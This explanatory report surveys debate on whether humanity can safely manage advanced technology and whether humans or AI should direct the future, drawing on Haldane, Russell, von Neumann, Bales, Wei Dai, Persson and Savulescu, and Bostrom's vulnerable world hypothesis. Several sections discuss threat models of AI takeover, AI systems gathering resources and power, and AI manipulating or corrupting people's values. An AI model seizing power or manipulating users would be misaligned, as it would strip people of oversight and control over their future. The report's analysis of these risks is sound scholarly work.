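# Can Humanity Manage Advanced Technology Safely, and Does It Matter Whether Humans or AI Direct the Future?

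## The two questions and the terms they need

Debate about humanity's long-run prospects with advanced technology centers on two questions. The first is whether humanity can handle very powerful technology without catastrophe. The second is whether having humans rather than artificial intelligence (AI) systems make the decisions affects the risk of catastrophe and the quality of the future that follows. Here, "very powerful technology" means any technology that would give its holders abilities far beyond those of people today, whether through thinking machines or through people altered to think better.

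The answer to one question affects the answer to the other. Someone who fears AI because its goals might be foreign to human ones has a reason to prefer the slower work of improving human minds. Someone who expects people to misuse any great power has much less reason to prefer it, since people with improved minds could still misuse power. Someone who doubts both fears may ask why a well-made AI should govern worse than existing governments do.

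### Three early statements

The argument is about a century old. In *Daedalus; or, Science and the future*, a paper he read to a Cambridge society in 1923, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane (1924) expected the largest changes to come from biology. Part of the paper is an imagined undergraduate essay, set 150 years in the future, which describes children grown outside the womb from 1951 onwards. Only a small, selected part of the population supplies the parents, so each generation in the story improves on the last, with more first-class music and fewer convictions for theft. Haldane also recalled Samuel Butler's vision of machines that take over human activities one by one and finally replace humans as masters of the planet, so the paper raised the prospect of both enhanced humans and ruling machines.

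He raised the obvious objection himself, that man armed with science is like a baby with a box of matches. He replied that science makes old evils so destructive that people at last have to give them up. He thought the First World War had made war that destructive and that the League of Nations was a first result, though it might take "another world-war or two" to convert the majority. He saw hope only if mankind could adjust its morality to its powers.

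The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924), in *Icarus or The Future of Science*, answered that long experience of statesmen had made him sceptical. Science helps those in power carry out their purposes more fully, which is a gain only if the purposes are good. His example was eugenics, which both men discuss with an ease that few readers will now share. He argued that a state with the power to sterilise people it judged mentally deficient would in time treat opposition to the government as proof of deficiency, and that officials who bred for better types would breed for the types they liked. He was no more hopeful about improving character directly. If physiologists could kidnap the world's rulers and inject them with benevolence, they would first have to take the drug themselves, since otherwise they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by injecting recruits with ferocity. The same difficulty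 applies to what later writers call moral enhancement, the use of biomedical means to change people's dispositions so that they behave better.

Thirty years later, after another world war, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) argued in *Can we survive technology?* that the crisis came from scale, not from human character, accidents or errors. He had contributed to the work at Los Alamos and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. Industrial societies, he argued, had always absorbed the strains of new technology by spreading over more territory and joining into larger political units. Because human reaction times and habits stay roughly fixed, faster machines had mostly extended operations over a wider area, and by 1955 that area was close to the whole earth. He thought bans would not help, because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and an authority able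 to enforce a ban worldwide would be a sign that nations had already solved their quarrels. He could recommend only a long series of small, correct decisions, and noted that the human species had met similar tests before and come through "after varying amounts of trouble".

That thought offers little comfort, because a species that had failed such a test would not be there to remember it. Haldane's reply has a different weakness, which is that it allows so much time for learning that it is hard to refute. He accepted that a failed attempt at world order might set mankind back a couple of thousand years, which a geologist would hardly notice. The lesson did not hold in the one case he offered. Von Neumann observed that the revulsion against war after 1914–18 gave way within twenty years, under the strain of a serious crisis.

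### The routes to greater-than-human capability

Superintelligence is a mind, artificial or biological, far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain. Four routes might lead to superintelligence, or part of the way there.

AI is the fastest-moving of them. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) describes two loops that could speed it up further: AI tools help researchers build better AI tools, and profitable AI attracts money that pays for more research. He notes that diminishing returns could undermine both. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The number of AI systems that developers could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, tenfold from efficiency and 2.5-fold from extra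 hardware. If those trends lasted until AI matched the whole human research effort, total effort would then rise sharply, and the paper estimates that a century of technological progress would take less than ten years. That estimate depends heavily on the trends lasting, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would lag behind.

Genetic and medical enhancement works on the human body. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can choose among embryos by their genes, geneticists might one day edit embryos for ability, and drugs might sharpen attention or memory in adults. Choosing or editing embryos is slow because the child has to grow up. The section on the view that humans should become smarter covers how much embryo selection could raise intelligence. Raising human intelligence by genetic, medical or technical means is called intelligence amplification.

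Brain emulation would mean scanning a particular brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it as a computer program. If this worked, the copy would have the person's memories and character, but it would run at software speed and be easy to duplicate, so it is hard to classify as either "human" or "AI". A brain-computer interface is a more modest technology that passes signals between the nervous system and a computer. It might one day give people superhuman ability by letting them use a machine's memory or reasoning as if it were their own.

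The routes differ in the motives they start from. Enhanced people and emulations begin with human motives, good and bad, while an AI system has whatever goals its training produces. They also differ in pace, which revives the old worry about fixed human reaction times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a thought experiment in which the events of the past century run ten times faster. In it, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum.

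By late 2026 AI was far ahead of the other routes. The Hindi daily Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts twelve major models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 over the year to that point. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 points. OpenAI restricted another model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers; in testing it had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. None of this is evidence that AI has good judgement about how to run a society. Human enhancement had moved much less.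 Companies in the United States were selling genetic scores for embryos, and implants had let some paralysed people type or speak through a computer. For emulation, researchers had published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024. It has about 140,000 neurons, compared with some 86 billion in a human brain.

### What "who is in control" runs together

In this report, a human-directed future is one in which humans, enhanced or not, make the decisions that shape the long run, and an AI-directed future is one in which AI systems make them. The contrast is useful, but "who is in control?" combines at least four questions: who makes the decisions, whose values the decisions serve, how competent the decision-makers are, and what checks they face, meaning who can stop, correct or remove them.

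If a dictator's AI systems obey him perfectly, the future is human-directed because a human decides everything, but only one person's values count. His competence is uneven, since the machines make him very good at getting what he wants but don't improve his judgement about what to want. Russell made this point about science in general, that technical knowledge does not make men sensible in their aims. Most of the checks on the dictator are also gone, because a ruler whose soldiers and clerks are machines no longer depends on people who might refuse an order.

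An elected government might ask an AI system what to do and nearly always follow its advice. Ministers would sign the orders, but the system's recommendations would determine what happens. If the system served the citizens faithfully, far more people's values would count than under the dictator, and the decisions might be better informed than any cabinet could make alone. Voters and courts could still overrule the system, but this check would work only as well as someone could tell good advice from bad. Russell noticed a similar gap between formal authority and actual control in the companies of his day, whose directors were in practice free of the shareholders they answered to.

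Anyone who cares only that a human decides would have to prefer the dictator, which few people would. Bales notes the same contrast in passing, distinguishing a cruel dictator's loss of control over society from a democracy's.

Bales also defines three terms for what people could lose to AI. Humanity is disenfranchised to the extent that humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation. People suffer domination when others hold illegitimate power over them, and incapacitation when they lose the capacity to build flourishing lives. An AI system that steered civilisation but left daily life comfortable would cause disenfranchisement without much incapacitation. Under the dictator, nearly everyone else lives under domination, but humanity is not disenfranchised, because the definition counts one man's whims as human influence. The advised government is harder to classify. If its AI system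 gradually shaped what ministers and voters believed and wanted, humans would keep their formal influence, but the AI would shape how they used it. Bales does not class this as disenfranchisement but thinks it raises similar issues, and it is a good reason to ask what checks are in place as well as who signs off on decisions.

### Catastrophe, alignment, takeover and lock-in

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what the future could have been. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known version, which Bales quotes, covers events that "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for desirable development. Such life could include machines, so if humans died out and worthy AI successors flourished, the first definition would count this as a catastrophe but Bostrom's might not. Some of the disagreement between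 the views in later sections is about that future. People with different values will also disagree about what is "desirable", and so about which comfortable, permanent arrangements count as a loss.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, or what is good. These can differ greatly, as with the dictator's AI, which does just what its user intends but not what is good. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against the view, held by many people who expect superintelligence, that alignment alone decides everything. Besides AI takeover, it lists the danger of a human takeover "by whoever controls superintelligence", new weapons, and unsettled questions about the rights of digital beings. Aligned AI could help with some of these problems, but others would arrive before it did, and an agreement to share power is feasible only before anyone has the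 power to refuse it.

Takeover means that an AI, a person or a small group seizes decisive power over the world. AI could also come to direct the future without a takeover, if people hand decisions over on purpose or drift into a world too complex for them to steer. The usual argument for expecting AI takeover starts from the observation that money, resources and influence help with almost any goal, so a system built to pursue goals has a reason to gather them. Bales argues that it doesn't follow that humans would lose power, because power, in the sense of being able to do things, is not a fixed stock. A researcher who cures cancer becomes richer and also leaves other people more capable. For humans to lose out, an AI would have to gain its power at their expense or use it against them. That could well happen, but he concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment require extremely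 strong AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative.

Lock-in is a state of affairs that can no longer be changed from within. Past tyrannies have ended when rulers died, armies mutinied or neighbours invaded, and a world regime with machine enforcers might face none of these. Lock-in could preserve something good, but it would also preserve the mistakes. Russell gave an early description of something close to lock-in. His "only solid hope" was that one group, perhaps the United States, would dominate the world. He supposed that the defeated would give up after the first half-dozen revolts failed, and that the victors, feeling secure, would then grow milder. He gave little evidence that the victors would grow milder, and even he wondered whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable.

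### Five views

Writers on the two questions fall roughly into five camps, which sometimes overlap. One holds that human flaws make every route unsafe, because the same poor judgement and untested values would shape both AI and human enhancement. Another sees the danger in competition, which would push whoever is in charge, human or machine, to take risks that nobody would choose alone. A third, more hopeful camp thinks societies learn to manage dangerous technology, usually after it has done some harm. A fourth wants humans to stay in charge and become smarter, so that abler people make the hardest decisions. The fifth argues that AI rule need not be worse than human rule, given how humans have ruled so far.

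## The view that human flaws make every route unsafe

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currencies, thinks that people are unsafe as well as the machines that AI safety research usually focuses on. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) writes that humans "can't safely serve as builders, overseers, or alignment targets for powerful AIs". An alignment target is the person or group whose wishes an AI system should serve. He extends the claim to other extremely powerful technologies. If he is right, improving humans before building AI offers less protection than it seems to, because flawed people would choose the improvements.

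The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu reached a similar conclusion by a separate argument. They worry that people care too little about strangers and the future, while Dai worries mostly that people think badly about what matters.

### How human values could fail

Dai calls failures in humans "human safety problems" when they parallel two kinds of failure in AI systems. In a distributional shift, a system encounters situations unlike those it learned from and behaves unreliably. An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered to make the system err badly, such as a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. Dai sees humans as a kind of machine intelligence that evolution put together with little foresight, so he expects human values to have the same faults.

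This parallel raised his estimate of the danger. He had thought of human flaws as something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. He came to think that people behave sensibly only in a small range of possible situations, and often behave badly outside it.

His 2018 example is a game on a very powerful computer. The player discovers that the game has accidentally evolved a species of creatures that seem to be sentient, and must decide whether it is permissible to shut the game down. The answer might depend on whether the player saves the game first and ever means to resume it. It might also matter if the same creatures appear in every run and other copies of the game will keep running elsewhere forever. The player might even owe the creatures happier lives than the game gives them. Few people have settled intuitions about these cases, since nothing in their past could have given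 them any. Leaving the game on could also be a mistake, because if shutting it down is permissible, the player could be wasting resources that might have done much more good.

A reader who trusted instinct over reflection told Dai that someone following a grand theory may conclude that they should kill a class of people to bring about a golden age, while their gut tells them it is wrong. Dai replied that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience and can't guide anyone far outside it. Another reader tried to settle the questions about the game with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that the great wrong is to destroy unique knowledge and experience irreversibly. On that principle, the player may delete identical copies and shut down a saved game that someone might resume. Dai then imagined two isolated computers with one creature in each, where one creature can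 blow up the other computer for a small reward. Nobody else ever had access to the victim's knowledge, so destroying it deprives nobody else, and the principle seems to allow the killing. The reader answered that he had only meant the principle to fit a variety of real-life cases, which concedes much of Dai's point, since Dai was discussing cases unlike those.

An AI system could cause such failures while trying to help. It could give people power, or put them in new circumstances, faster than their moral development could keep up. It could invent pleasures that some part of human motivation can't resist, as video games and social media already do in a milder form. An AI that searched for whatever its users liked most would in effect be searching for inputs that break their judgement. A sincere attempt at moral advice might produce arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. New technology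 would cause some of these problems even without AI, but Dai worries that AI will speed up technology more than the understanding people need to handle it.

Rival AI systems, or their owners, could also corrupt people's values on purpose, and Dai thinks the attackers have an advantage. A manipulator can easily measure success by checking whether the target now agrees, and AI systems learn well when success is easy to measure. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. Blocking all messages would also block the conversations through which people improve their views. A fanatic who is certain, for example, that only the glory of his god matters can tell his AI to block anything that might change his mind, but someone who is still unsure what to value can't do that without giving up on finding out.

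Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the parallel with AI systems was weaker than it looks. People can reason explicitly, which should help them notice when a situation is strange and their quick reactions may not apply. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in settings very different from the one humans evolved in. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but argued that they can also err in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, or one can be so confident that it overrides the other. He suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases in which people had already exploited such weaknesses. These cases are good evidence that human persuaders can corrupt the values of many people at once, but weaker evidence that people behave sensibly only in a narrow range of situations, because outsiders living through the same events often saw what was wrong.

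Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepted that some inputs make people behave badly, and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone. He disagreed mainly about how important the problem was compared with others and how much anyone could do about it. His approach to alignment separates the people who train an AI system from the people who later use it. Researchers must deal with the trainers' flaws to get an AI that tries to help its users at all. He suggested other measures for the users' flaws, such as AI systems that are especially good at helping people clarify what they want, safer default settings in products that could manipulate people, and more influence for highly wise people. He expected AI systems to do most of the thinking about this problem in the long run, but accepted that a lot of damage could happen before they were able to. Separating trainers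 from users makes the alignment problem more manageable, but does much less to address Dai's larger worry about what users will ask for.

### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Bad judgement about values would matter less if the future did not depend on it. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, argues that it does, because a good long-term future requires right answers to many philosophical questions that humans find hard. He knew of five ways in which AI development might still turn out well:

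- Humans solve the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
- Humans solve metaphilosophy, which means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build an AI that can do philosophy for itself.
- The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans or from simulations of them.
- Everyone agrees to halt technological progress after AI but before the settlement of space, and humanity spends thousands or millions of years on philosophy. Writers call such a period a long reflection.
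- AI systems remain corrigible, meaning open to direction and correction by their users, and enough users care about philosophy to keep a large share of the future safe until the answers arrive.

Dai thinks something would probably go wrong with each route, given human safety problems, competitive pressure and the difficulty of coordination. Philosophers have argued about the main questions of ethics for over two thousand years without settling them, so the prospect of programming the answers into an AI looks remote. Halting progress would require an agreement that nearly everyone keeps. Corrigible AI needs users whose values stay intact in the meantime, and it may have to ask them about many choices that it can't make alone. Some of those questions could corrupt the person who answers. A sceptical reader called the list of routes an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that he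 had never claimed it was complete, and that when people work on a problem for years and find every plausible approach difficult, that is some evidence that the problem is hard.

He had earlier proposed a partial way around human corruption. The AI's final standard would be the considered view of a group of idealised humans, such as brain emulations living together in familiar and supportive virtual surroundings, out of reach of manipulators. Running these emulations would take too much computing power at first, so the AI would begin by learning from actual humans. Once it was powerful enough, it would work out what the idealised group would conclude, and could discard any errors the actual humans had picked up in the meantime. Shah objected that he would often trust the people in a situation over idealised people reasoning about it from afar. Christiano answered that the idealised humans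 could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their views.

Shah was most optimistic about corrigible AI. He called the philosophical problem real and noted that almost nobody was working on it. But he expected overseers who cared about philosophy to also think about the risk of their values drifting, and to tell the AI to be careful. Dai replied that if AI systems answer to overseers or companies rather than end users, those overseers hold tremendous power, which corrupts people in its own way.

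Their deepest disagreement was over whether AI would help with philosophy. Shah reasoned that humans are good at technology but only just capable of philosophy, so AI may have more room to improve on them in philosophy, and the gap between technology and philosophy could narrow. He called the intuitions behind this fragile and probably wrong. Dai expected the gap to widen, because developers will pay for the technical ability customers want and the economy already spends far more on technology than on philosophy.

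There is also a technical reason to expect AI to advance technology more than philosophy. Computer scientists rank some problems in a "polynomial hierarchy", where problems near the bottom have answers that are quick to check even when they are hard to find. Dai suggested in 2018 that several approaches to alignment would speed up intellectual progress on problems of that sort. Philosophy may sit much higher in the hierarchy, or outside it. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog agrees that the largest obstacle is that people generally can't verify the answers to philosophical questions. The post is more hopeful than Dai and describes concrete scenarios in which AI could do good philosophy, but it doesn't claim that success is guaranteed. If AI turned out to be good at philosophy, most of the five ways would become easier. Nobody has a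 test for whether it is, because the test would have to distinguish good philosophy from persuasive philosophy.

### The eight flaws

*The Long (Self-)Correction* contains Dai's fullest account of human flaws. Three of the eight flaws concern competence. Humans have no workable moral framework, since consequentialism (which judges acts by their results), deontology (duties and rules) and virtue ethics (character) all have serious problems. They are bad at philosophy and at long-term strategy. They are also badly calibrated, which means they don't realise how incompetent they are.

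Dai thinks the evidence of poor calibration is overwhelming and gives two examples. One is FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, whose founder said he was earning money to do as much good as possible. The other is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which in its early years hoped to build a safe superintelligence itself. Dai argues that people in both cases tried to maximise their impact while taking their philosophical and strategic competence for granted. One critic replied that FTX looked like fraud with bad incentives and had little to do with philosophy. Another thought the case showed that a workable framework already exists, because the founder would have avoided the disaster by following ordinary rules. Two examples from one small social circle are weak evidence for a claim about humanity, though many readers could add their own.

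Two further flaws concern motives. Dai writes that human morality is in practice a kind of status game, which in most places discourages careful strategy and philosophy. He has argued elsewhere that the vast majority of people have no wish to work out what is right by careful reasoning. People also want positional goods such as power and social rank, which one person can gain only if others lose. These wants drive much of human behaviour, but almost nobody mentions them when discussing AI safety or the long-term future. Dai admits that talking openly about status might backfire by making people care about it more. A critic suggested that society may depend on status, because it motivates much useful work and because people's deference to institutions, including mediocre ones, keeps those institutions going, so anyone who removed it would need a replacement.

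People are also easy to manipulate, and can go badly wrong on their own. Dai mentions flattery, infatuation, hero worship and spirituality, along with plausible-sounding philosophies such as Ayn Rand's Objectivism and the dialectical materialism of Marxist states. Another flaw is that humans don't understand the nature of philosophy, so they don't know how to fix many of these faults even in principle. The last is that they don't see how flawed they are, or how closely human and AI safety problems are connected, so they put too much faith in partial solutions, such as making AI systems obey people or making sure the right people win the race to build AI.

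Dai chose these eight because they "seem hard to fix even with AI assistance or intelligence enhancement". He left out the ignorance of the average person and poor large-scale coordination. The list suggests why the eight might resist outside help. People who can't say what makes philosophical reasoning good will struggle to train an AI to reason well about philosophy, or to tell whether an enhanced person is doing it better. Overconfident people see no need for help, and people who are easy to manipulate can't be sure that the help is honest. Greater intelligence doesn't remove the wish to outrank others and may make people better at doing so.

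Dai does not argue this flaw by flaw, and some flaws look more treatable than others. An AI might reduce manipulation by warning users when someone is flattering them. Weather forecasters are well calibrated, partly because they find out the next day whether they were right. Philosophers get no such feedback, which is a reason to take Dai's pessimism more seriously about philosophy than about manipulation. One critic thought the real bottleneck was large-scale coordination, which Dai left out. Dai's own remedy, a long delay, depends on coordination because it fails if one country or company refuses to wait.

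### The argument in steps

Put as numbered premises, Dai's case comes to something like this:

1. Very powerful technology allows irreversible choices, and a good long-run future depends on getting the philosophical questions behind those choices right.
2. Human values and judgement are reliable only in fairly familiar conditions, and very powerful technology creates unfamiliar ones.
3. Humans are poor at the philosophy and strategy they would need, and mostly don't notice this.
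4. Help from AI systems or higher human intelligence will not reliably repair these flaws in time.
5. So anyone who builds very powerful technology soon, by any route, takes an unacceptable risk.
6. Humans have slowly corrected flaws of this kind before, so it is better to delay and protect the conditions for further correction.

The weakest premise is the fourth, that neither AI help nor higher intelligence will repair the flaws in time. Dai supports it mainly by saying that the flaws "seem" hard to fix. Without this premise, the argument would not cover every route, because the sensible course might be to build modest AI assistants or raise human intelligence, and let the assistants or the smarter humans deal with the rest.

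The claim that a good future depends on correct philosophical answers is also open to doubt. One reader of the 2019 post distinguished a pretty good future from the best possible one, and suggested that the first might need far less philosophy. Dai accepted that there is "a significant chance that we could just get lucky", but thought it a bad idea to rely on luck when trying to reduce existential risk. His argument supports caution, but it is a weaker claim than a prediction of disaster. Another reader proposed that people avoid optimising hard for any set of values and start with changes that nearly everyone accepts, such as ending poverty. If societies could do this, fewer of their choices would be irreversible and philosophical mistakes would do less harm. It is unclear whether they could do so while competing with one another.

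### How pessimistic Dai is

Dai thinks humanity could still succeed through a "Long Self-Correction", a long process of repairing human flaws before anyone builds superintelligence. His main reason for hope is that humans have "seemingly, mysteriously, made progress" on these flaws over a very long time. If people preserve the conditions for that progress, and give nobody the power to derail it permanently, it may build on itself until humanity can justify reshaping the universe. He also sees a very real chance that the process will fail.

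In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai writes that in the nearer term, at least one of the AI risks other than takeover will probably stay above an acceptable level without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades. One such risk is to the welfare of AI systems, since protecting it may require an understanding of consciousness that nobody has. A participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion described his preferred plan as an AI pause combined with the enhancement of human intelligence. That plan fits awkwardly with a list of flaws that enhancement would supposedly struggle to fix, but the two are consistent if enhanced people would still have to do the slow work of correction and would be somewhat better at it.

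Dai objects to building powerful technology now, with people and methods as they are, but he does not favour human rule for its own sake. In 2018 he suggested that AI might be an opportunity to transfer power from "probably unsafe humans" to new AI systems designed to be safe from the start. Apart from a durable pause, his main hope has been for AI systems that are both aligned and highly competent at philosophy.

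The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote about the long reflection in *The Precipice* (2020), replied to the 2026 post that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He is also encouraged by the moral progress of the last three thousand years, much of it the work of small and scattered groups. He thinks the process should succeed if humanity removes the traps it could get stuck in and allows enough time. Ideally the process would take thousands of years. He put the upper limit in the millions, because a longer delay would start to lose an appreciable share of the future. He was less sure about the diagnosis that "humans are bad at philosophy", and said he did not quite know how to make it into a meaningful statement.

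Ord and Dai differ about when humanity becomes safe. Ord would first deal with the immediate threats to survival and then take time to think. Dai believes humanity will be secure only once the correction has largely finished. Even a humanity protected from every outside danger could drift early on towards a bad destination, or stop thinking too soon out of collective overconfidence. Ord expects such problems to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, but a society that had already drifted might no longer recognise them as problems.

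Dai's hope rests on progress that happened "mysteriously", and without knowing what caused it, nobody can know which conditions to preserve. One reader offered an explanation that gives little comfort, arguing that machines made slavery less useful and cameras made public cruelty riskier, so behaviour improved while motives stayed much the same, as the treatment of farm animals shows. Another reader asked how anyone would know when humans had become safe, suspected the answer was "never", and thought this would make the proposal unworkable.

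### Persson and Savulescu on moral motivation

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Persson and Savulescu argue that even people who reasoned well would be badly equipped for modern technology, because their moral feelings are too narrow. They begin by arguing that it is easier to harm people than to help them, because there are many more ways to damage a working body or society than to improve it. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever have the chance to save that many. Technology increases the power to both harm and help, and as weapons become more destructive and easier to get, a small group or one person may become able to kill millions.

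They argue that human moral psychology developed in small groups with simple tools, when people could affect only their neighbours and the near future. People still care most about family and friends and about what will happen soon. They feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they allow, and less responsible when many others contribute. Their sympathy also does not grow with the number of victims. Climate change triggers all these weaknesses at once, since billions of people each add a little to a harm that falls mostly on strangers and later generations. Democratic governments find it hard to act because voters would have to make sacrifices for people they will never meet.

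The authors conclude that education and institutions will probably not be enough, and that researchers should also look for biomedical means of moral enhancement. They hope to strengthen altruism and a sense of justice, which they believe have a partly biological basis. They do not claim that an effective treatment exists. The evidence available to them came largely from small laboratory studies of substances such as oxytocin, a hormone that appeared to increase trust. Later attempts to reproduce this effect have had mixed results, and some experiments suggest that oxytocin makes people favour their own group, which is close to the fault the authors want to correct.

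Russell's story about injecting rulers with benevolence already contained one objection, which is that if humans are morally unfit, unfit humans must design the treatment, choose its targets and agree to take it. Persson and Savulescu recognise this circularity but answer that all moral improvement has the same problem, since imperfect parents and teachers have always brought up children and have sometimes made them better than themselves. The comparison holds for cautious research and voluntary use, but it is less convincing for a programme that covers a whole population. Teachers disagree with one another and pupils can reject what they hear, whereas a drug or a genetic change would spread one group's idea of goodness much more evenly. In a 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu had suggested that a safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, because the people who most need it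 are the least likely to want it. A state with that power could use it much as Russell expected states to use eugenics.

The philosopher Émile Torres raised a different problem in *Moral Bioenhancement and Agential Risks* (2017), which asks how the treatment would affect people who might want to cause a catastrophe. It might make someone who kills from a lack of empathy less dangerous. But some people could want to destroy humanity for moral reasons, such as a belief that ending all suffering justifies ending all life, or that humans are a disease of the natural world. More compassion or a stronger sense of justice could make these people more determined.

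Persson and Savulescu can answer that they want moral enhancement to go together with better knowledge and reflection. A person who both cared more and reasoned well would presumably see what was wrong with killing everyone. But this answer relies on good moral reasoning being available, which Dai doubts. If someone holds a mistaken theory about suffering and can't see the mistake, moral enhancement that strengthens their motivation to act on it makes them more dangerous.

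## The view that competition makes the danger, whoever is in charge

Dai, Persson and Savulescu think the danger comes from human flaws. Others think it comes from the situation people are in, so wiser humans or better AI systems would fail in it too. Von Neumann gave an early version of this view in a 1955 essay, where he blamed the scale of technology rather than human character.

Suppose two companies are close to building superintelligence, and both know that five more years of work would make it much safer. If the more careful company launches now, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. If it waits, its rival will launch first, with a 20% chance. The careful company therefore launches, because that halves the risk, although both companies would have preferred to wait and face a risk of perhaps 1%. The numbers are invented, but *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes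 this predicament in a note on the race to build superintelligence. It can arise even when both companies are sensible and well-meaning, as long as each doubts that the other will wait.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which he attributes to luck because nobody has been especially careful about what to invent.

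His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing, so they can't reliably stop a person or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns.
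- The world has a limited capacity for global governance, so no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are involved.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. This is a lower bar than existential catastrophe, though a 15% death toll would still be more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

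Bostrom sorts the possible black balls into four types. Type-1 covers technology that makes mass destruction too easy. His example begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, some glass and a piece of metal were enough. Science students could then have destroyed cities, and some people would have done it out of hatred or delusion, for ransom, or to see what happened. If the apocalyptic residual contains one person in a million, it has about 8,000 members today, and they would not need to coordinate.

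In what Bostrom calls a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. By the mid-1960s both Cold War superpowers could strike back after a surprise attack, largely because submarines kept some of their missiles hidden. If submarines had been easy to track, the side that struck first might have escaped nearly unharmed, and mutual fear could have started a war that neither side wanted. Bostrom also puts the race to build superintelligence in this category, because competing developers have an incentive to impose a risk on everyone else.

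In a Type-2b case, a great many actors each do slight damage because they benefit from it. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive than the real one, in which ordinary emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. In a Type-0 case, a technology has a hidden flaw that causes harm nobody intended and that better coordination would not have prevented. For example, a physics experiment might start a reaction that turns ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

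The two Type-2 cases best support the claim that the situation is to blame, because people with ordinary motives cause the damage. Type-1 depends on rare people with terrible motives and Type-0 on a mistaken belief, so better character or judgement would, in principle, help with both. It could also help with Type-2a, since Bostrom grants that the option of a safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries that regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. "Whoever is in charge" therefore overstates the view, because character still matters even though competition makes some disasters hard for decent people to avoid.

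### Four remedies and their costs

Each remedy removes one condition of the hypothesis. The first is to restrict technology. A general halt would require people nearly everywhere to stop inventing, and Bostrom thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, governments could discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers and pay for better monitoring of disease outbreaks. This gains time, but it can't solve a problem for which no good defence exists.

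The second remedy is to change people's motives, as Persson and Savulescu hope to do. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of destructive people, the "apocalyptic residual", would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with a future technology. It could be one or thousands, and Bostrom treats each tenfold step in that range as equally likely. Halving the residual moves it by about 0.3 of a tenfold step, which prevents about a tenth of the disasters if the range covers three steps and about a twentieth if it covers six. Changing motives is more promising for Type-2a, where only a handful of leaders may matter.

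The third option is extremely effective policing. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems interpret the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. The more serious drawbacks are political. Such a system could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down dissenters, and people who knew they were always being recorded might stop saying anything unusual. Even if the system were built but left switched off, whoever took power next could turn it on. Policing at home also does little to reduce rivalry between states and may even worsen it, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own citizens.

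The remaining option is global governance, in which an institution with enough power could forbid all states from using the dangerous technology. But such an institution would reduce useful competition between countries and be further from its citizens than any national government. It would also be hard to create, as the limited results of decades of nuclear arms control suggest.

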